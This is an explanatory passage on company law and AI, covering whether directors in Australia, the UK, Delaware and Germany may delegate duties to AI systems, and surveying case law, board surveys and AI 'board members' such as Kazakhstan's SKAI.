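# Can Company Directors Delegate Their Responsibilities to AI Systems?

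## What does a board do, and what does it mean to call its duty non-delegable?

Company directors may delegate much of their work to other people, but they remain answerable for how they do so. Lawyers often express this by calling a director's duty non-delegable. The rule developed for delegation to people such as managers, committees, accountants and valuers. Directors now also use AI systems, meaning software that turns data into predictions, recommendations, text or decisions, and companies run parts of their business on such systems. How well the rule applies to AI is mainly a question of company law, though it also involves some data protection law and financial regulation. The answer differs between Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Delaware, the US state where many of the largest American companies are incorporated.

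### Companies, boards and directors

A company is a legal person separate from the shareholders who own it. It holds property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, but it can only act through people. Its shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which either manages the business or directs those who do. In a small company, the same two people may own the shares, sit on the board and serve the customers. The board of a large company appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy, budget and accounts, decides the biggest deals and leaves nearly everything else to managers.

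An executive director sits on the board and also has a management job, typically as chief executive or finance director. A non-executive director has no such job, works part-time, and is there to question and supervise the managers. (German public companies put the two roles on separate boards, one to manage and one to supervise.) Non-executives learn about the company largely from the board pack, the set of papers that directors receive before a meeting, and the managers they supervise write most of it. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, treats limited time and information as the basic constraint on boards. This constraint is also why a tool that reads 400 pages in a minute appeals to them.

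Directors owe their duties chiefly to the company. Four of those duties matter here.

The duty of care requires directors to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Australian case about the board of the casino operator Star Entertainment, Justice Lee said that every director must at least take reasonable steps to be in a position to "guide and monitor" management. He said that non-executive directors need not involve themselves in daily operations and may expect managers to report problems to them, but may not substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter that belongs to the board. In the lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales endorses much of the judgment.

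Independent judgment means that directors consider others' advice but make the decision themselves. Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006 states this duty expressly. Australia has no direct equivalent. However, Bell explains that Australian directors must still give a matter adequate consideration and keep their discretion, and that they breach their duty if they neglect matters or blindly follow someone else's directions.

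Good faith requires a director to be honestly trying to serve the company. The oversight duty requires directors to set up reporting and control systems and to respond to what they show, especially red flags. A red flag is a fact that would make a careful director suspect that something is wrong and inquire. Delaware lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case, and tie it to good faith, so a director is unlikely to breach it through carelessness alone. In Australia and Britain, supervision falls mostly under the duty of care.

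### Delegating, relying and using a tool

The board of a company that runs garden centres lets the head of sales set prices. This is delegation, because the board has given someone else the power to make a decision that would otherwise be its own. The directors may never learn what the prices are. When the board considers buying a new site, the directors read a valuer's report, discuss it and vote to buy. This is reliance, because they made the decision themselves using information that someone else supplied. Before the vote, one director used a spreadsheet to check whether the company could afford the loan repayments. The spreadsheet is a tool. Nobody else made a decision or gave advice in that calculation, and any error in the formula is the director's own mistake.

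The differences have legal consequences. The Australian Corporations Act, for example, has separate sections for delegation and reliance. Under section 198D, the directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise, and the delegate must follow their directions. Section 189 covers reliance on information or advice from employees, professional advisers, experts, fellow directors and officers, and board committees. A court presumes that the reliance was reasonable if the director relied in good faith and after independently assessing the material. For employees and outside advisers, the director must also have had reasonable grounds to think the source competent. The Act has no separate section for tools, so a director who misuses one has to defend the result under the ordinary duty of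 care.

AI systems are hard to classify because the same product can fill all three positions. At the garden centres, it might add up the bids from five suppliers, write a page recommending one of them, or change the price of every plant overnight without anyone checking. The head of Australia's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), told directors in March 2026 that AI can do good or harm "like any tool". That is a fair comment on risk, but it settles very little about how to classify AI in law. A director can open a spreadsheet and read the formula, and a valuer signs the report and will answer questions about it. A chatbot's recommendation reads like the valuer's report but has no professional behind it, and often no formula that anyone can inspect. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the directors still made the decision, and whose reasoning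 they based it on.

### What "non-delegable" means

Directors delegate all the time, company statutes expect them to, and no large company could run otherwise, so calling their duty "non-delegable" is literally wrong. Directors do keep a smaller, more personal set of jobs, which are to choose a suitable delegate, give proper instructions and limits, monitor the results and step in when something goes wrong.

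Suppose the head of sales at the garden centres misjudges the spring season and prices the roses too high. The company loses money, but the directors probably haven't breached any duty, because they picked an experienced person, set a target margin and looked at the sales figures every month. Now suppose the directors had given the job to the chairman's nephew, who had never sold anything, and had then set him no limits and ignored three reports that margins were collapsing. The pricing errors might be the same, but the directors would be in breach because of how they chose and supervised him.

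Some matters also require directors to do part of the thinking themselves. Others may prepare the annual accounts, for instance, but in *ASIC v Healey* (2011) Justice Middleton held that directors who approve financial statements must understand them and focus on their content. Directors who no longer exercise any judgment over a decision have abdicated it, and choosing the delegate carefully does not excuse them.

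The phrase "non-delegable duty" has a harsher meaning in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, than in company law. In tort, a party under a non-delegable duty is liable for a contractor's fault, however careful the party itself was. A school in England can be liable for the negligence of an outside firm that teaches its pupils to swim, even if the school checked the firm's record thoroughly and had every reason to trust it. In company law, choosing a delegate carefully is a large part of a director's defence.

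People who write that directors' duties are non-delegable "even when AI is used" sometimes confuse the two meanings and imply that a director is liable for every error a system makes. Australian law does not go that far, but it shows why the confusion is understandable. Section 190 of the Corporations Act starts with a rule that resembles tort, making a director responsible for what a delegate does with a power as if the directors had done it themselves. The director escapes that responsibility by having believed on reasonable grounds, at all times, that the delegate would act in line with directors' duties and the company's constitution. The director must also have believed, in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable and competent. The director's liability therefore depends on whether this trust was well founded,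 which is difficult to establish with an AI system.

### What directors ought to do, and when they have to pay

A standard of conduct describes how directors ought to behave, while a standard of liability describes when a court will make them pay, or impose some other sanction, for failing to behave that way. The two standards are nearly the same for a car driver but can differ widely for directors.

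The gap between how directors should act and what they are liable for is widest in Delaware. Directors there ought to inform themselves and act with care, but a court will not normally hold them liable for a careless decision unless they were grossly negligent. Most large Delaware companies also have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness alone. The business judgment rule widens the gap further by protecting honest, informed and disinterested decisions from second-guessing in court. The usual justification is that business decisions look worse in hindsight, and that directors who had to pay for every bad one would stop taking risks that shareholders want.

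Australia has a narrower gap. The test is ordinary reasonable care, and ASIC can take directors to court without waiting for the company or its shareholders to sue, as it did in *Healey* and *Bekier*. Directors can still plead sections 189 and 190 and a statutory business judgment rule in their defence. British courts also apply a reasonableness test, but they can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably if that would be fair.

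If directors approve a takeover on the strength of an AI-written summary that none of them checked, almost any lawyer would say they should have checked it. Whether they will have to pay depends on how careless they were, whether an error in the summary caused the loss, which defences they can use, and who sues them and where. If the summary happened to be accurate, there may be no loss to recover, even though their conduct was just as poor. Most guidance for boards on AI is about conduct. A 2024 ASIC report, for example, advised directors to know how their companies use AI, how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information, and what risks they could reasonably foresee. A director who ignores such advice has behaved badly in the regulator's view but is not liable for that reason alone.

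### The directors' AI and the company's AI

Bell begins by separating two uses of AI, with labels borrowed from the Australian scholar Andrew Godwin. An insurer might use a model to decide which claims to pay, which would come under "governance of artificial intelligence", while a director of that insurer might paste the board pack into ChatGPT the night before a meeting and ask for the five main points, which would be "governance with artificial intelligence".

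The claims model mainly raises an issue of oversight. The directors did not build it and will not see its individual decisions, so the question is whether they made sure that somebody controls it and that problems are reported to them. The chatbot summary raises issues of care and independent judgment, namely whether the director still read and thought enough to form a view. The choice of product also matters. A system that the company has built or configured for itself gives it some control over data and security, while a public chatbot may carry greater risks for both.

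The line is not perfectly clear. Bell expects knowledge of how the company uses AI to become a growing part of each director's own duty of care. In an intermediate case, managers use AI to write the board papers and the directors read them without AI, perhaps not knowing it was used to write them.

### How boards use AI now

Survey results differ, partly because the surveys ask different people different questions. The accounting firm PwC surveys directors of US public companies. In its *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025), 35% of the 556 directors who answered the question said their boards had brought AI into their oversight role. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), which draws on the following year's survey of about 600 directors, puts the figure at 40%. That is slow growth given how fast the technology moved over that year. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors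 Survey* (2026), 35% of the 561 who answered listed overreliance on AI, and the resulting weakening of human judgment, among their top three AI concerns.

Personal use of AI seems to go beyond anything that boards have agreed on. Bell cites a finding from the Institute of Directors, a British membership body, that 62.5% of business leaders used AI in some capacity in their work, about half of them only "sometimes". The institute's *Policy Voice full survey results March 2025* (2025) gives the sample as 687 people, who answered in February 2025, but its web page on the same survey, *Policy Voice March 2025* (2025), gives 605 members answering in March. The 62.5% figure covers all of a leader's work, not just the boardroom, so it does not contradict PwC's lower number. In the institute's *Major blockers to AI adoption in British business*, only 49% reported that their organisations used AI.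 If both percentages describe the same respondents, at least one in eight was using AI for work in an organisation that, as far as they knew, was not.

The people who organise board meetings often do not know whether directors use AI for them. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey from March and April 2026, mostly of company secretaries and in-house lawyers, at 92 public and 14 private companies. Among those at public companies who answered each question, 47% worked for a company that did not expressly support AI in board work, and 71% did not know whether their directors had used it for meetings in the past six months. Boards that did use AI mainly had it analyse reports, summarise papers and suggest questions for management. Some respondents' comments suggest that part of this use was by managers preparing papers rather than directors reading them.

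In September 2026 Jørgensen reported that 49% of directors were reviewing which board decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. This figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from an index published by Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and employs Jørgensen, and the article gives no sample size. Directors who are still reviewing the question have also not settled it. Of the 72 public-company respondents who told Deloitte about their rules for directors' use of AI, 51% had no board-specific policy or guidance, and only 8% had a stated expectation that a human would review the output or check its accuracy.

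## How much may directors hand to other people under ordinary company law?

Directors can delegate most of a board's work, provided they keep supervising it. Courts have seldom objected to delegation itself. In most of the leading cases, directors got into trouble for what they failed to do after delegating. Only a fairly small group of decisions had to stay with the board, and the size of that group varies by country.

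### Where the power to delegate comes from

The directors of a British company get their powers from its articles of association, the rulebook its shareholders adopt. Many companies use the model articles, a standard set published by the government. Under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, the directors manage the business and may exercise all the company's powers, although the shareholders can instruct them by special resolution, which takes a 75% vote. The next article, *Directors may delegate*, lets the directors delegate any of their powers under the articles to whatever person or committee they think fit, to any extent and on any terms. They may also allow the delegate to pass the power on, and they may revoke the delegation.

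This can be consistent with section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, which requires every director to exercise independent judgment, because the section also allows directors to act in a way authorised by the company's constitution, which includes the articles. The government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* say that, without such authority, directors may not subordinate their powers to the will of others, "whether by delegation or otherwise". The notes add that section 173 neither gives directors a power to delegate nor removes one.

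Directors can be authorised to delegate a task and still do so carelessly. Section 174, *Duty to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence* (2022), compares a director with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge, skill and experience expected of anyone doing that director's job, plus any further knowledge the director has. A retired banker on the board of the garden centres therefore has to read a loan agreement as a banker would, and a director who has never seen such an agreement cannot use that as an excuse.

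Directors can delegate a great deal within these rules. Kids Company, a British children's charity that collapsed in 2015, was closely identified with its founder and chief executive, Camila Batmanghelidjh, and a court later had to decide whether she had in effect been a director. Birketts' *Kids Company and the delegation of authority*, a law firm's note on the judgment, reports that Justice Falk thought her central role typical of an effective chief executive. She was using powers delegated by the board and remained under its supervision, even though those powers were large and she sometimes exceeded them.

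### Delegating without understanding

Barings was Britain's oldest investment bank when it collapsed in February 1995. Its trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, ran what his superiors believed was a "switching" business, which bought and sold derivatives on different exchanges to profit from small differences in price. Such a business should carry little risk and earn modest returns. Yet Leeson reported profits that made up a substantial part of the whole group's, while he kept asking head office in London for cash to cover his positions. He received £300 million in total. He had actually lost about £827 million, and the Dutch group ING bought the bank for £1.

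The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a teaching case study, describes the failures the court found in the supervision of Leeson. He controlled both the front office, which made the trades, and the back office, which recorded and settled them, so he was in effect checking his own work. Nobody objectively assessed his trading despite the unusual profits, or challenged his requests for money even as the sums became enormous.

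The directors' ignorance of the business made this worse, because they mistook the best warning sign, the large profits, for good news. Someone who understood switching would have wondered how a nearly riskless trade could earn so much and why it needed so much cash. Justice Jonathan Parker called it a truism that a manager who doesn't properly understand a business cannot make informed decisions about it.

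The November 1998 judgment *In Re Barings Plc* set out three propositions that lawyers still quote. Directors have a continuing duty, collectively and individually, to know and understand the company's business well enough to do their jobs. They may delegate functions to people below them and trust those people "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise the work. How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including each director's role. The size of the business and the director's experience also count, and the court expected more of highly paid directors.

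The judge disqualified Andrew Tuckey, the deputy group chairman, from being a company director for four years. Ronald Baker, who was responsible for Leeson's products, got six years, and Anthony Gamby got five. The Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in *In re Barings plc (No 5)* in 2000, but said that a breach of duty is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a director unfit. *Barings* is therefore not direct authority that directors who supervise badly must pay damages. But English judges have adopted the three propositions as a description of the duty of care itself.

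### Deferring to a colleague

Directors can also leave their judgment to another member of the board, often without any formal delegation. In *Re Westmid Packing Services* (1998), one director dominated the others and used them for his own purposes. Lord Woolf, in the Court of Appeal, said that dividing responsibility is permissible and often necessary, "but total abrogation of responsibility is not". Each director had to find out about the company's affairs and join in supervising them.

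Directors who do nothing can be held liable for losses, as happened at Lexi Holdings, a British lending company. Its managing director, Shaid Luqman, took tens of millions of pounds from it while his two sisters sat on the board and did nothing. According to a 2009 Court of Appeal judgment, the trial judge declared that the sisters had breached their duties "by reason of their total inactivity". The appeal judges went further and held them liable for large losses, because they had known of their brother's convictions for dishonesty and had not acted.

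In *Madoff Securities International v Raven* (2013), by contrast, the court dismissed the claims against the directors. Bernard Madoff, the American fraudster, owned almost all of a London company that paid millions of dollars to an associate of his, supposedly for research. After his fraud came to light, the liquidators sued the London directors for approving the payments. Justice Popplewell accepted that directors have personal responsibilities which they cannot escape by leaving everything to a dominant colleague. But he said that running a company requires some give and take, and that a director may defer to colleagues who seem to be acting in the company's interests, even without being fully persuaded. The directors had no reason at the time to think Madoff was dishonest, and his reputation and success gave them some reason to trust his view of what the research was worth.

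The difference from *Westmid* is one of degree and is not always clear. RPC's *Oscars 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide to section 173, says that directors must resist pressure from shareholders, advisers and other directors, but may rely on advice if they use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it. A director who gives way is normally safe if they thought about the proposal first but not if they didn't, although the minutes will show the same vote in both cases.

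### When trust becomes unreasonable

Australian courts have said more about what makes trust reasonable. *Daniels v Anderson* (1995) concerned AWA, an electronics company whose young currency trader lost about A$50 million in the 1980s while appearing to make profits. AWA sued its auditors, who argued that its own directors had been careless too. The auditors had noticed weak controls and told managers but not the board.

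The New South Wales Court of Appeal did not hold the non-executive directors liable, but the majority rejected the older idea that a non-executive may do nothing until somebody reports a problem. All directors must take reasonable steps to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management, a phrase Justice Lee applied to Star Entertainment's board three decades later.

*ASIC v Adler* (2002) gives the most practical list. Rodney Adler, a non-executive director of the insurer HIH, arranged for an HIH subsidiary to pay A$10 million to a company that he controlled. Part of the money bought HIH shares, and part bought risky technology investments from Adler's own interests. The chief executive, Ray Williams, let the payment go ahead without proper safeguards, and it bypassed the company's investment committee. In judging whether a director had reasonably left a matter to somebody else,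 Justice Santow looked at:

- whether the task was one that could properly be left to that person
- whether anything had happened that should have made the director inquire
- whether the director honestly believed the person to be trustworthy and competent
- how risky the transaction was, and what kind of transaction it was
- what the director had done to check
- whether the director was an executive or a non-executive

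The court banned Adler from managing companies for 20 years and Williams for 10. The list has no scoring system, and strength on one point may not make up for weakness on another. For example, a director who knows that a delegate is dishonest cannot reasonably rely on that person, even for a small, routine job.

Once warning signs appear, a director can rely much less on earlier trust in others. CMS's *Delegation or abdication* (2005) describes an English case about Finelist, a listed company. Its non-executive deputy chairman, who also chaired the audit committee, received serious allegations of financial irregularities and of misconduct by the finance director, and failed to deal with them properly. The court disqualified him for three years and the chief executive for four.

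### Why Centro's directors could not leave the accounts to others

Centro, an Australian group, had borrowed heavily to buy shopping centres. Its 2007 accounts classified about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. They also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group gave after the financial year ended. The accounts therefore made it look as if Centro had much more time to repay its lenders than it did. A few months later, in the credit crisis, it could not refinance.

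In *ASIC v Healey*, the directors had approved accounts that contained errors. Experienced finance staff had prepared the accounts and PwC had audited them, and both had missed the errors. The directors had not hidden anything, and they argued that they were entitled to trust the staff and auditors on a technical question of accounting. Justice Middleton accepted that they could take advice, but he held that they had breached their duties.

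His reasoning rests partly on the Corporations Act, which requires the directors to declare, by resolution, whether in their opinion the accounts comply with the law and give a true and fair view. An accountant can supply the figures and even draft the declaration, but cannot form the directors' opinion for them. If they sign without considering the accounts, they declare an opinion they have not formed.

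These directors could also have caught the errors. They knew about the short-term loans and the guarantees from earlier board papers, and the distinction between debt due this year and debt due later is basic. If they had read the accounts carefully, they would have asked why so little of the debt appeared under current liabilities. They complained that the board packs were too long and complicated, but Middleton replied that a board can control how much information it receives and in what form.

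Under *Healey*, directors are not responsible for every mistake in a set of accounts. The directors' defence would have been much stronger if the error had been hidden in a subsidiary's ledger or had involved a difficult accounting standard. The penalties were fairly light. The non-executives received no fine or ban, the chief executive paid A$30,000, and the finance director was banned from managing companies for two years.

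### Delaware's line between delegation and abdication

The cases so far were decided mainly on how directors behaved. Delaware courts also examine the arrangement itself and can strike it down before anyone has lost money.

Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The words "under the direction of" let the board leave daily work to managers. Section 141(c) lets the board use committees of directors, but no committee may change the bylaws or approve most matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote, such as a merger.

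Courts judge other arrangements by a test from *Abercrombie v Davies* (1956), which is whether the arrangement stops directors, to a very substantial extent, from deciding management questions for themselves. In *Canal Capital v French* (1992), the court said that directors may not delegate the duties that lie "at the heart" of management. Else and Pileggi quote this passage as settled law in *Corporate Directors Must Consider Impact of Artificial Intelligence for Effective Corporate Governance*. Canal's board still won the case. It had hired an outside firm to manage the company's investments, but could cancel the contract and dismiss the firm at any time.

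Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, reviewed decades of these cases and concluded that directors violate section 141(a) when they hand a core task to someone else and bind themselves to accept the result. In *Clarke Memorial College v Monaghan Land* (1969), a board let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, above a minimum price. The court held the delegation invalid because the officers' view of the company's best interest might have differed from the board's. In *Field v Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to issue shares at a ratio that an appraiser would later choose within fixed limits. The court held that invalid too, because the directors had committed the company before seeing the appraisal. By contrast, a board that asked a financial adviser to recommend a ratio, and then chose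 the ratio itself, had not delegated improperly.

After *Field* and a similar case about a merger, the legislature relaxed part of this rule by amending the statute. A board may now set the price of shares or the terms of a merger by reference to facts outside the agreement, including another person's determination. A statute can therefore allow someone outside the board to make even a core decision.

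A board may also limit its own future choices considerably without abdicating. In *Grimes v Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract let him leave with up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had "unreasonably interfered" with his management. A shareholder argued that the directors had in effect given him control of the company. The trial judge thought the clause ill-conceived, but neither he nor the Delaware Supreme Court found an abdication. The Supreme Court reasoned that every serious business decision rules out others, just as a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. The directors could still overrule the chief executive if they were willing to pay him, and the shareholder had not shown that the company was unable to do so.

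A large enough payment could change the answer. In 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, let a similar claim proceed against the medical technology company Masimo, where replacing only two directors could have entitled the chief executive to as much as $1 billion. A board can usually take power back. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), the same court upheld a supermarket company board's decisions to suspend and then dismiss its chief executive.

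### What the Moelis litigation changed

The day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that required its board to get written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, for eighteen kinds of action, covering practically everything a board does. In February 2024 Laster held that these requirements broke section 141(a), writing that under them "the Board is not really a board". He distinguished them from ordinary commercial contracts, in which a lender, for example, may forbid a borrower to pay dividends but does not take over its governance.

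Many listed companies had similar agreements with large shareholders, and the legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) in 2024. Despite section 141(a), the new section lets a company agree with current or prospective shareholders to restrict its own actions or to get someone's consent before acting. It did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* appeal continued under the old law.

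On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The complaint came nearly ten years after the agreement, so the court did not decide whether the founder's consent rights were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis*, 2026). It did not rule on the substance of the new section either.

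The court did change what happens to an agreement that exceeds the legal limits. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, explains that such an agreement is now voidable, not void, if the company could have achieved the same result lawfully, such as through a clause in its charter. A voidable agreement remains in effect until someone successfully challenges it, and a challenger who waits too long may lose.

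*Abercrombie* and *Grimes* therefore still determine when delegation becomes abdication, except in contracts with current or prospective shareholders, for which the 2024 amendment changed the rule. If a board gave the same eighteen consent rights to a consultant who neither owned shares nor planned to buy any, section 122(18) would not help. The board would have to defend the contract under the older cases, though the new rule on delay might protect it if nobody objected in time.

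### Germany's reserved core

In Germany, section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the management board of a public company to run the company on its own responsibility. This protects the board from outside instructions and also limits what it can delegate. Shareholders cannot normally tell the board how to manage, whereas shareholders of a British company can do so by special resolution. The supervisory board cannot take over management either, although certain transactions may need its consent.

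German lawyers also read section 76 as reserving core leadership decisions for the management board. These usually include setting the company's goals, planning and organising the business, controlling its performance and filling the most senior posts. Employees and advisers may prepare these decisions and carry them out, but the board has to make them. Its members may divide departments among themselves, but each must still monitor the others' departments. The British model articles contain no comparable list, and a British court would more likely ask whether the directors had kept enough control in the circumstances.

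### What lawful delegation requires

Despite these differences, the four legal systems have much the same requirements. Suppose the board of the garden centres wants its property manager to buy land for new sites.

The board needs a power to delegate the job. A British board looks for that power in the articles, an Australian board has it under section 198D, and a Delaware board can delegate to officers and employees under its general power to manage. The directors also need some reason to think the manager suitable, such as several good purchases for another retailer, rather than a long friendship with the chairman.

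They should then set limits, perhaps a maximum of £2 million for each site, no borrowing and an independent survey before every purchase. The manager will then know which decisions to bring back to the board, and the directors can check her reports against the limits. At least some of the figures in those reports should come from somebody else, since Barings relied on numbers that Leeson's own back office produced. The directors have to know enough about land to notice a strange result, though they needn't become surveyors.

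Suppose the third site costs twice as much as the plot next door, and the seller turns out to be the manager's brother. The board can no longer rely on her good record. It has to find out what happened, and probably suspend her authority in the meantime.

The core matters reserved to the board are harder to define. The manager may choose a site, but she should not decide that the company will stop selling plants and become a property developer. The State of Delaware counts long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among a board's own decisions. Approving the accounts is also reserved to the board, as are decisions that a statute gives specifically to the directors. Greenwoods' *Can a director delegate their powers and responsibilities* gives the British example of the power under section 175 to authorise a director's conflict of interest, which a board cannot pass to a committee.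 Many companies also keep a written list of reserved matters, which can be much longer than the law requires.

The legal systems differ most in what happens when a board delegates improperly. In Britain and Australia, the leading cases mostly followed a collapse or scandal and ended in bans, penalties or liability for losses. In Delaware, a shareholder may challenge an excessive delegation while the company is healthy, but will find it much harder to hold directors liable for poor supervision, because a *Caremark* claim requires proof of bad faith. The test to apply to AI systems is whether directors had the power to delegate the task, had good grounds for trusting the system within clear limits, and kept enough understanding and control to supervise it, investigate warning signs and make the board's own decisions.

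## Can an AI system be a director or receive delegated powers?

An AI system cannot be a director in Australia, Delaware, the UK or Germany, because company law in all four requires directors to be persons and does not count software as one. Whether a board can delegate to an AI system is less settled. Bell thinks it cannot, for much the same reason, but he said so in a lecture, not a judgment. A board may also be able to get a similar result to delegation by treating the system as a tool.

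### Who may be a director

Section 201B of Australia's Corporations Act allows only "an individual who is at least 18" to become a director. This excludes companies, as the Australian Institute of Company Directors notes in its guide *Who can be a director*, and it also excludes software. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires every director to be "a natural person", meaning a human being. In Germany, members of both the management board and the supervisory board must be natural persons with full legal capacity.

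The UK is the least strict of the four. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director, so its other directors can be companies. (Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but governments did not bring the ban into force for at least the next ten years.) Section 250 only defines a director as including any person who occupies the position, though Ashour, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, reads it as requiring every director to be human. An AI system still cannot be a director, since it is neither a human being nor a company. Someone could in theory set up a company, let an AI system make its decisions and appoint that company to a board. But if it were a British company, it would need a human director of its own, who would owe it the usual duties.

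Courts can also treat people who never took the title of director as directors. A shadow director is a person whose instructions or wishes the real directors are accustomed to follow, such as a retired founder who still tells the board how to vote. A chatbot whose recommendations a board had followed every month for two years would fit this description well, except that it is not a person. Bell says this is why an AI system cannot be a shadow director in Australia, although a company can. He also asks why it cannot be one, if the rule is meant to catch whoever has real influence over a company, and whether the AI provider or the company using the system should then be liable. He leaves both questions open.

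The provider, unlike the software, is a legal person. But a firm that sells the same chatbot to a million customers is unlikely to be a shadow director, because it has no particular wishes about how any one of them should be run. A consultant who configured a system to steer one board towards the consultant's own ends is much more likely to be one. Calling the software itself a shadow director would achieve little, because it cannot pay damages and a court cannot usefully ban it from managing companies.

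### AI "board members" in practice

Several companies have nevertheless announced AI directors or executives, though most of the titles mean less than the headlines suggested. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed an algorithm named Vital to its board. Fergana, a news agency covering Central Asia, reports that Vital could vote on investments. But Bell, drawing on work by the legal scholar Florian Möslein, says Vital was never legally a director and could observe but not vote. It was also too simple to count as AI by today's standards.

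In 2022, Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid robot", became rotating chief executive of the main subsidiary of NetDragon, a Chinese games company. A chief executive need not sit on the board, and announcing the title does not prove that the system had any legal powers. An industry forum later named Tang Yu China's best virtual employee of 2024, and "employee" may describe its role more accurately than "chief executive".

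International Holding Company of Abu Dhabi introduced Aiden Insight in 2024 as a board observer. It follows discussions live and offers data and recommendations, but has no vote. In the same year, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales appointed a chatbot called Alice Ing as an adviser. The software company Diligent now sells an "AI Board Member" that analyses board papers and tracks follow-up tasks. Whatever their titles, all three are tools or sources of advice.

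In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented SKAI, a system built on a Kazakh language model and supplied with the board's decisions since 2008, as an independent board member "with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025)). Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions. SKAI took part in its first meeting later in October, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the year so far, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

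The fund seems to count SKAI as a full member of its board. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a stock exchange notice from September, put the board at six members. After one more human joined in December, KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) put it at "eight people", so the total seems to include SKAI. In August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI as a member, but without the "Independent Director" label that four of the humans had.

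Kazakh law appears not to allow an AI system to be a director. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's note for investors, points out that the country's law on joint stock companies allows only natural persons to be board members. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, Samruk-Kazyna replied that its own statute lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this provision covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible, and that the general law applies wherever the fund's statute has no rule of its own. Ospanov's reading seems better, and if it is right, the AI system on the fund's board acts as a director without legally being one.

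The practical danger is that somebody will challenge the board's decisions. Ospanov asks whether SKAI counts towards the quorum, and who signs its ballot when the board votes without meeting. If a human operator signs, a court might see that as delegation by a board member, which Kazakh law forbids. The note advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a decision is invalid.

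If all seven members of the original board voted, SKAI's vote could decide a question only when the six humans split evenly. Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told Fergana that people would write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never see them. Whoever wrote the prompt might therefore have the deciding influence in a tie.

### Bell's argument against delegating to AI

Few boards want to appoint an AI system as a director, but many more might want one to approve loans, set prices or choose suppliers. For this, they would rely on their power to delegate.

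Bell argues that section 198D of the Corporations Act does not give directors the power to delegate to an AI system. The section's list of possible delegates ends with "any other person", and an AI system is not currently a person under the Act. Directors who delegate to one anyway cannot rely on the section to protect them.

Simpson Grierson, a New Zealand law firm, reaches the same conclusion about section 130 of New Zealand's Companies Act 1993, which also provides for delegation to persons. The British model articles similarly let directors delegate to a "person or committee", and the Delaware Code lets a company's charter transfer the board's powers to a "person or persons". However, a Delaware board's everyday delegation to its officers rests on its general power to manage, so the argument has less textual support there.

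The statutes' use of the word "person" makes sense, even though their drafters weren't thinking about chatbots, because a delegate is supposed to exercise discretion. This is explicit in Australian public law, where a delegate forms their own opinion and acts in their own right, according to HWL Ebsworth's guide for government officials, *Delegations and Authorisations in the APS* (2019). Company delegates have less freedom, because section 198D requires them to follow the directors' directions, but they still owe duties, can refuse an improper instruction and may have to explain themselves in court. An AI system can produce an explanation when asked, but it owes the company no duties.

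Ashour suggests that shareholders could let directors delegate to an AI system by changing the company's constitution, since section 198D applies "unless the company's constitution provides otherwise" and British directors who follow their constitution are acting within their powers. The suggestion works better for Britain, where the power to delegate comes from the articles and shareholders may write it more widely. In Australia, the quoted words read more naturally as letting a company restrict delegation than as letting it add new kinds of delegate. In either country, directors given this power would still breach their duty of care if they used it to put an untested system in charge of lending.

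Bell's lecture does not bind any court, and he presented his views as general observations. If he is right that directors cannot delegate a power to software, the consequences are also milder than they first appear. Section 190 makes directors responsible for a delegate's acts, and gives them a defence, only when they have delegated a power under section 198D. Without a delegation, they would lose the defence but also escape that special responsibility. A court would presumably apply the ordinary duty of care instead, and ask whether it was reasonable to let the system do the job with the checks in place.

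### The system as a tool

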